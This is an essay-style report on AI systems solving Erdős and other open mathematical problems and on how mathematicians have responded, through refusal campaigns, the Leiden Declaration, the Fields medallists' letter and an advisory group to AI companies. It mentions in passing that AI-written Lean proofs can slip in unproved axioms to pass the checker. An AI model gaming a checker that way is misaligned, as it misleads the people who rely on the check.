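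The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no number divides another. Erdős scored each set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member a, using natural logarithms. The set {2, 3, 5} scores about 1.15, and the set of all primes scores about 1.64, the highest score possible for a primitive set of numbers above 1. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if all the members are very large, the score can't be much more than 1. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had proved a limit of about 1.4 and then got stuck.

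The model's approach was to start from a large number and repeatedly divide it by randomly chosen factors. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) describe this random walk in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*. From 12, for example, the walk goes to 6 with probability 28%, to 3 with probability 28% and to 4 with probability 44%. Every number on the walk divides the ones before it, so the walk can land on at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of landing on each member therefore add up to at most 1. With suitable starting points, the probability of landing on a large number n is about 1/(n log n), which is what n adds to the score, so the score can't be much above 1.

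Price contributed a prompt, which is included in pr337h4m's thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. In it, he told the model not to search the internet and called the problem a test of creative proof-writing. After 80 minutes, the model produced an answer, which Price sent to his friend Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate. Barreto saw that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao shortened it, and the resulting paper, with Price among its eight authors, uses the method to settle several related conjectures.

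A single prompt isn't much of an achievement on Gwen Bradford's account, but Price had put in more work than that. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he and Barreto had been trying batches of problems since December. They found that the model did badly if they admitted a problem was unsolved, so they made it sound easier. Price gave each answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until the proof looked workable. On Christmas morning they announced what they thought was a first, but a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had published the solution in 1977.

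Their success seems to come partly from being early. Bloom was surprised that most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, when the companies had better ones. Arb Research also got several proofs of the primitive-set theorem from GPT-5.4, so somebody else would probably have found one soon. In May a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each.

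Amateurs still have plenty of problems to try. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 645 as open or unresolved on 17 October 2026. However, the best of them are expensive to solve with AI. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AI systems on 68 problems that Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3%. Newer models may well do better, but the companies that own them can use them on these problems too.

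### Who reads the proofs

Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics at a Belgian university a decade earlier, has had a different experience of the same website. In November 2025 he posted a proof, worked out without AI, about sets of whole numbers not divisible by the square of any prime. Another user, Terence Tao, thought he had found a flaw, but after they debated it he agreed that the proof was right. Van Doorn told Quanta Magazine that the site had "honestly changed my life".

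Van Doorn now says that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers. He takes an idea from a model, tries to understand it, then simplifies and generalises it. His proofs are easier to read than the model's. He compares himself to someone who plays the piano for pleasure and wouldn't hire a machine to play instead. He used to work alone, but people now invite him to think about problems with them. Very few Galaxy Zoo volunteers said they joined mainly for company, but it may matter more to people who stay.

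The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Van Doorn, an amateur, has carried on. One would expect this difference if amateurs care less about being needed, but two people are a tiny sample, and van Doorn does care about being first. In 2024 he took six months off work for mathematics because he expected AI to overtake him and wanted his projects "to be mine".

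Price and van Doorn support opposite views of what AI does for outsiders. One view is that it lets people without a degree or a university post take part in real research. The other is that it makes them operators who pass on proofs they can't read and leave experts to find the mistakes. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify his solutions, and he needed Barreto, who had connections, to get them checked. Both men used subscriptions that an AI researcher had given them.

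The volume of papers is a problem for experts. Bloom says that people without much mathematical background now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked, and that "no human is going to read it". Vakil told the Quanta Magazine panel that he won't check the proofs strangers send him. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension if they submit papers containing unchecked AI output to arXiv, the main site for sharing new papers in mathematics and physics.

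Alex Kontorovich points out that a machine with a 1% success rate will get ten good papers out of 1,000 problems. Reviewers would still have to find those ten. If the other 990 proofs look equally convincing and each proof takes an expert a week to check, the search would take one expert about 20 years. Someone who posts a proof without reading it saves an afternoon but may give an expert a week of work.

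The maintainers of the Erdős site have responded to AI-generated proofs with guidance on making them more credible, rather than a ban. Tao particularly recommends formalising such proofs in Lean, but warns that a Lean proof can still be worthless if AI wrote it without an expert's supervision. The AI may get the statement subtly wrong or add extra axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Someone could add the hardest step as an axiom and "prove" the rest. Rute (2025) advises that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Bloom (2025) said he wanted no AI features on the site, so that it could remain a "purely human benchmark".

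If experts had already vetted the statement, a computer could reject nearly all of the 990 bad proofs, and the second view would be much weaker. Outsiders could then submit whatever they liked without burdening anyone much. They would still be operators unless they did what van Doorn does. AI now lets outsiders produce research results, but they have to work to understand them, like everyone else.

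### Whether professionals could work like amateurs

Governments still have reason to pay researchers even if amateurs will do research for nothing, because modern amateurs rely on professionals at almost every step. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers look at pictures from telescopes that taxpayers and foundations paid for. A laboratory had to make the Foldit players' proteins before anyone knew whether they folded. Bloom started his website while he held a research fellowship, and the people who made sense of Price's proof had university posts.

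The amateurs also relied on an education that somebody paid for. In the Galaxy Zoo survey, nearly 70% of American respondents aged 25 or over had at least a bachelor's degree. More than 80% of all respondents were men, and about 90% lived in rich countries. Science that depended on volunteers would probably draw on a narrow group with time and money to spare, much as science did in Darwin's day.

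Volunteers also choose work they like. The Cosmic Dawn astronomers had about 350,000 objects to classify but showed volunteers only the brightest 47,347, because most of the faint ones would have looked like featureless smudges and people would have been bored. Professionals do much dull work because it is their job. Machines could take over much of that work and leave the interesting work to anyone who wants it, which would make amateur science more practical than it has been for a century.

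Mathematics would suit this arrangement best, since it needs no laboratory. But van Doorn could follow Tao's objection because he had spent years at a university learning from professional mathematicians. If nobody paid mathematicians, today's amateurs could carry on for the rest of their lives, but far fewer people could join them.

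## How scientific communities have responded

Professional mathematicians began organising to protect their field before AI had solved any of the most famous problems in mathematics. Some want colleagues to refuse AI, while others want to write rules for it, advise the companies that make it, or change how mathematicians work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares their position to a science-fiction story in which a society has to reorganise around a superior intelligence that hasn't arrived yet. Mathematicians also have to choose a response before they know how capable the machines will become.

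### Refusing AI

*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) is the best-known case for refusing to use AI in mathematics, and calls for "total opposition" to its use. Max Weinreich, a specialist in algebraic dynamics, drafted the essay in late July, after an experiment earlier that month had alarmed him. Ronnie Cheng had finished an ordinary research paper in combinatorics and, before releasing it, gave the problem to an AI system called Danus. Without seeing Cheng's paper, Danus wrote its own with an equivalent proof.

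Weinreich argues that a paper certifies that its author practised mathematics and came to understand a piece of it completely, and that a paper written by AI certifies neither. He doubts that people can specialise in digesting machine proofs instead, because he thinks mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it up. He also points out that Terence Tao disclosed that AI had generated the thoughts in his published explanation of the Jacobian counterexample. Weinreich compares such a future to an old chess trick, in which a novice plays two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both without playing well.

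The chess trick fairly describes someone who passes on explanations without following them, but not Dana Moshkovitz, who had to work out what the Unique Games proof was doing. One of Weinreich's own proposals also counts against his claim about writing. He wants journals to recognise "co-owners" of a paper, including anyone who later shows the understanding people expect of an author. That would make little sense if only the people who wrote a paper could understand it that well.

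His other proposals rely on mathematicians' control of their own institutions. Departments would reserve some posts for people who avoid AI, and would give AI-free papers more weight in promotion. Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, wants a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems, and wants mathematicians to turn down jobs, gifts and partnerships from AI companies (Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*). In *Mathematicians need to act*, she takes trade unions as a model, including how they shame strike-breakers.

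Weinreich received about 150 emails from mathematicians. On 9 September, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, more than 100 people launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about 700 members by the end of the month. According to its announcement, *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), members publicly promise not to work for AI companies and not to publish AI-generated text. A promise to avoid AI in core mathematical work is optional. The association is therefore far from totally opposed to AI, since members who don't make that promise can get a proof from a model and write it up in their own words.

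Other people have individually chosen not to use AI. Lazić (2026), a mathematician at Saarland University, refuses to use it anywhere because he thinks giving up any skill diminishes what it means to be human, though that reasoning, taken literally, would also apply to pocket calculators.

When OpenAI released its 722 papers in October, the association called the release "a demonstration of power" rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (AHM's *Statements* (2026)). Aaronson thinks mathematicians should press AI companies hard to behave better, but he replied that anyone may work on open problems and that nobody could enforce a ban. He seems right about enforcement. The problems are public, and most of the October results took one prompt each, so a company hardly needs mathematicians' cooperation to work on them.

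This is a better reply to Chu's moratorium than to Weinreich's ideas about hiring. Regardless of what OpenAI does, a department can employ people who work without AI, although it would mostly have to trust that they do. András Juhász's objection that keeping machines out deprives the public of results is also much weaker against a department that reserves a few posts for such people than against a ban.

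Some of the reasons for refusing have little to do with mathematics. Weinreich suspects that running swarms of unsupervised agents is unsafe even when they are only proving theorems, and Chu has called for a global pause on AI. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the risk that AI poses to humanity (Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*). If these warnings are right, there is a strong case for slowing AI down even if human research has no value, so they don't affect the redundancy argument.

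### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians who want rules had started earlier. In September 2025 about 60 people from ten countries met at Leiden University to discuss machines in mathematics. Sixteen of them spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which they published on 2 June. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told Scientific American that he had never seen so much debate over such a short text. They named five values that they thought AI threatened:

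1. Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and help people understand why a result is true.
2. Particular authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness.
3. Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment.
4. Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance.
5. Mathematics produces understanding and judgement as well as results, often through research that people direct themselves.

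The recommendations follow from these values. Authors should say in each paper which AI tools and other software they used. They remain responsible for every argument and citation, and should never credit an AI system as an author. They should consider whether a smaller or open model would do, even if it takes longer. The drafters ask governments to regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing, and ask companies that work with mathematicians to meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another.

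The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. More than 2,100 people had signed it by 11 June, including Tao and Peter Scholze (Harris, 2026, *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*). Scholze, a Fields medallist who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, said that mathematics can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians, because ideas have to grow over years, as children do (School of Social and Political Science, University of Edinburgh).

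The executive committee of the European Mathematical Society decided not to endorse the Leiden Declaration. In August the committee called it a valuable contribution but wanted more attention to the opportunities AI might create (EMS's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026)). Michael Harris, who helped draft the declaration, finds this common criticism "frankly annoying" because news coverage has promoted those opportunities for years.

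Harris has a point about the coverage, but the society has one too. The drafters advise people on whether to use AI at all, and good advice has to consider what people would lose by not using it. The declaration acknowledges that protecting its values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results", but it doesn't specify how long a delay or for which results, which is most of what mathematicians disagree about.

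Weinreich makes the opposite complaint, that the declaration leaves its signatories too much room for interpretation. Companies have even more room because they did not sign it. Three months after the declaration appeared, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes paper with "OPENAI" as the only author.

### Twenty-five Fields medallists

That paper prompted a much angrier declaration, which 25 Fields Medalists wrote in about a week and published on 11 September. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) regretted that they hadn't had time to consult as widely as the Leiden group had.

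Like David Bessis, the medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of a new insight. Other people then spent years simplifying the insight until students could learn it from a textbook. Companies that use the problems as benchmarks get the solutions without the insight, often in a rush and without citing earlier work. The medallists warn that mass-producing answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They accept that AI could also help people understand mathematics, and they don't ask for a ban or any particular rule.

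Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing out the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125) and taking the differences between neighbours (7, 19, 37, 61). Taking differences again gave him 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He noticed that repeated differences of other powers also reach a constant. This didn't prove the theorem, but when teachers later covered the topic, he understood it much better because he had found it himself.

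Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, objects to the claim that solving problems is only a tool for reaching understanding. He says that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, try to understand in order to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. If he is right about his colleagues, AI threatens that group most.

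Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they are too easy on their own profession. Departments count papers and journals compete for results, and he finds it odd to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being good at it (Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026)). Six weeks later, the Harvard summit addressed part of this complaint by recommending less credit for first proofs.

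Proofs and Prompts published Doğan's reply beside one by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He says that finding a ship's longitude once took great skill, and nobody is sorry that satellites now do it. That comparison works for sailors, who only needed to know where they were, but not for people who want to know why a theorem is true.

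### Advising the companies

OpenAI responded to the medallists by asking several mathematicians to set up an external advisory board. The mathematicians decided to form an independent group instead and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI, announced itself publicly on 21 September with nine members, including Gowers, Ravi Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten. Members take no payment, publish their advice and offer it to any AI company.

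One member, Martin Hairer, had signed the medallists' statement. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, admits that companies can ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity, and that nine people can't represent all mathematicians. He joined because he thought that mathematicians could hardly complain about how companies publish results if they refused to say how to do it better, and that refusing would let OpenAI portray them as Luddites. The mathematician Jérôme Buzzi replied that companies could easily have hired people to teach them academic standards if they had cared, and that mathematicians would do better to organise themselves.

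OpenAI had told the group that it held a large number of unpublished results. The group asked mathematicians what the company should do with them and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), appeared on 29 September. They ask companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. For results that companies already have, the group asks for prompt release, followed by money to help people understand them. Existing non-profit bodies would distribute the money, so that neither the group nor the companies would decide who got it.

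A week later OpenAI released its results. It followed some of the detailed recommendations much better than others.

| What the group recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Release results as soon as possible | Released 722 papers within a week |
| Say how many problems the model failed to solve | Tried about 4,000 and reported results on 372 |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean code for 290 theorems, though about 38 lacked the main statement |
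| Write papers in a normal mathematical style | Published a Unique Games paper that Moshkovitz couldn't read without AI |
| Cite the papers that introduced the ideas | Gave citations in that paper that she often found irrelevant |
| Use an archive no AI company controls | Put the papers in its own online repository |

Aaronson says OpenAI released the papers on the group's recommendation, while the Association for Human Mathematics says the company ignored the group's central request, which was to stop. Both accounts are incomplete. OpenAI had the results before the group gave any advice, and the group wanted it to publish them quickly. Releasing the papers therefore didn't defy the group, though it also didn't show that OpenAI would stop.

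Later events suggest that the companies didn't stop. In late October the group asked OpenAI to release another result immediately. OpenAI had chosen some scientists to lead the work on it, and the group replied that everyone should have the same access (theHigherGeometer, 2026). In November Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof, which he had made with unreleased Anthropic models. The group seems to have influenced how OpenAI published but not whether the companies kept going, which is about what Hairer had expected advice to achieve.

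A smaller negotiation went better. When Math Inc overtook the volunteers who were formalising the sphere-packing proof, prominent members of the Lean community helped the volunteers respond. Avigad reports that the company then agreed to credit the team properly and promised to work with it openly on improving the code. The volunteers had leverage because a start-up that sells formal proofs needs the goodwill of the people who maintain Lean's library. Mathematicians have much less leverage over a company that only wants to prove a famous theorem.

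*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) agrees with Chu that mathematicians' best source of power is their control of refereeing and hiring. It favours using that power to negotiate terms with the companies, whereas Chu rejects negotiation.

### Changing how mathematicians work

Tao had sounded more hopeful at the start of the summer. In his July address to the International Congress, he called the situation "a very confusing mess" but predicted that mathematicians would emerge "stronger and more resilient than before". Howlett reports that the address came days after Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Tao had also recorded an interview for OpenAI, and some observers called him an "evangelist" for AI. Seven weeks later he signed the medallists' statement. Liking AI as a tool is compatible with objecting to how its makers behave.

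In March, Jeremy Avigad, who directs an American institute that promotes computer reasoning in mathematics, urged colleagues to "own" AI rather than fight it, having just seen how fast it was improving. In February, 11 mathematicians posted ten problems from their unpublished research in a project called First Proof, and a Google DeepMind system solved six in about a week. Avigad wants mathematicians to shape the technology for their own purposes and teach students to use it wisely. He also warns them not to take reassurance from the survival of professional chess, because schools don't make children study chess for 12 years and few people can make a living teaching it.

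Jacob Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he couldn't promise them research careers. When he received the Fields Medal in July, he announced that he would take leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

Weinreich calls Tao and Tsimerman determinists, because both seem to assume that mathematicians will have to use AI. Braverman makes a similar complaint about people who ask what will happen to mathematics, as if they were spectators. Although he and Weinreich both believe that mathematicians have a choice, Braverman accepts machines that prove theorems, which Weinreich would regard as giving up.

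In late October, Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford held a meeting at the Royal Society to discuss how mathematicians should respond. More than 750 people watched online, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*. Green said that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat".

In December, Rocco Servedio, Ran Canetti and Yuval Rabani were surveying theoretical computer scientists about how FOCS, one of their two leading conferences, should change. Computer scientists build careers on conference papers much as mathematicians do on journal articles. Conferences also have room for only a limited number of talks, so organisers can't put off deciding how to treat a theorem that its author got from a model.

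### Physicists and structural biologists

Physicists have had a similar dispute about credit. In October OpenAI produced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November (Kagan-Kans, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, 2026). They also complained that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work it relied on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). The medallists made the same complaint, but these experts had agreed to examine the result. Most physicists have less reason to feel redundant, since their theories still need testing.

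Structural biologists have mostly asked for more access to AI. In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to drugs and other molecules, but the paper didn't include the program's code. More than 1,000 researchers signed an open letter objecting that they couldn't check the work or build on it. Google DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so that November, for non-commercial use.

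Calls for refusal have come from mathematics partly because mathematicians have no experiments to go back to, whereas AlphaFold had helped the biologists with theirs. But the advisory group's complaint about private models is close to the biologists'. Both groups also depend on companies' goodwill. Silicon Reckoner quotes a *Financial Times* report that the decision to make AlphaFold freely available caused tension inside Google because it earned so little.

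### Who signs, and why

Mathematicians have signed most readily when signing committed them to least.

| What people joined or signed | What it commits them to | Number |
|---|---|---|
| "A Severe Misalignment" | Nothing specific | About 8,000 by late September |
| Leiden Declaration | Supporting rules for their own papers | At least 2,616 |
| Association for Human Mathematics | Public promises about jobs and writing | About 700 by late September |

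The pattern could also be due to the medallists' fame or to timing, since they published three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, when alarm was at its height. But the 8,000 signatures don't show that 8,000 people want to refuse AI. At a conference in Utah in August, Harris met some people who supported total opposition and others who wanted a moratorium, but all four colleagues he had lunch with one day paid for AI services and used them in their research.

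Tsimerman, like Gowers, didn't sign the medallists' statement. Tao supported the letter from the Royal Society's Fellows but couldn't sign it, because its organisers excluded anyone who had worked with the AI industry. The advisory group has no students or postdocs, although the Leiden drafters say that AI most threatens people early in their careers. Engineers, doctors and taxpayers, who use mathematics or pay for it, have had little part in these responses.

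Mathematicians who defend human research are also defending their jobs, and AI company employees have salaries and shares to protect. The economist Tyler Cowen is unusually frank about his own stake. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, Cowen (2026) is disturbed by the prospect that economists may stop carrying economic ideas in their heads, partly because his own status depends on those ideas. He still expects AI to benefit economics enormously.

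One way to tell principle from interest is to look for people who argue against their own interest. Gowers has had free access to OpenAI's models, but no payment. However, his group in Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and the success of language models removed one of its main reasons for existing. He had motives on both sides, so his position is harder to explain by either one. The association's promise not to work for AI companies is also good evidence of principle when it comes from someone who could get such a job, but weaker evidence from anyone else, who gives up little by making it.

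One can also ask whom a rule would benefit. The Leiden drafters would have to disclose their own use of AI, whereas reserving posts for people who avoid AI would benefit those campaigning for such posts. Funding can also create an unintended conflict of interest. Weinreich criticises First Proof because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded it. Its directors worked unpaid, but some of the money paid for research grants to the referees who judged those companies' systems.

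Someone's motives don't show whether their argument is sound, but they matter more when people have to take a claim on trust. The medallists' prediction that mass-produced answers could destroy fertile areas of research is such a claim, because nobody has had time to measure the effect. Researchers could start by tracking whether doctoral students avoid the fields that OpenAI's October papers covered, as they avoided foliations after Thurston's theorems.
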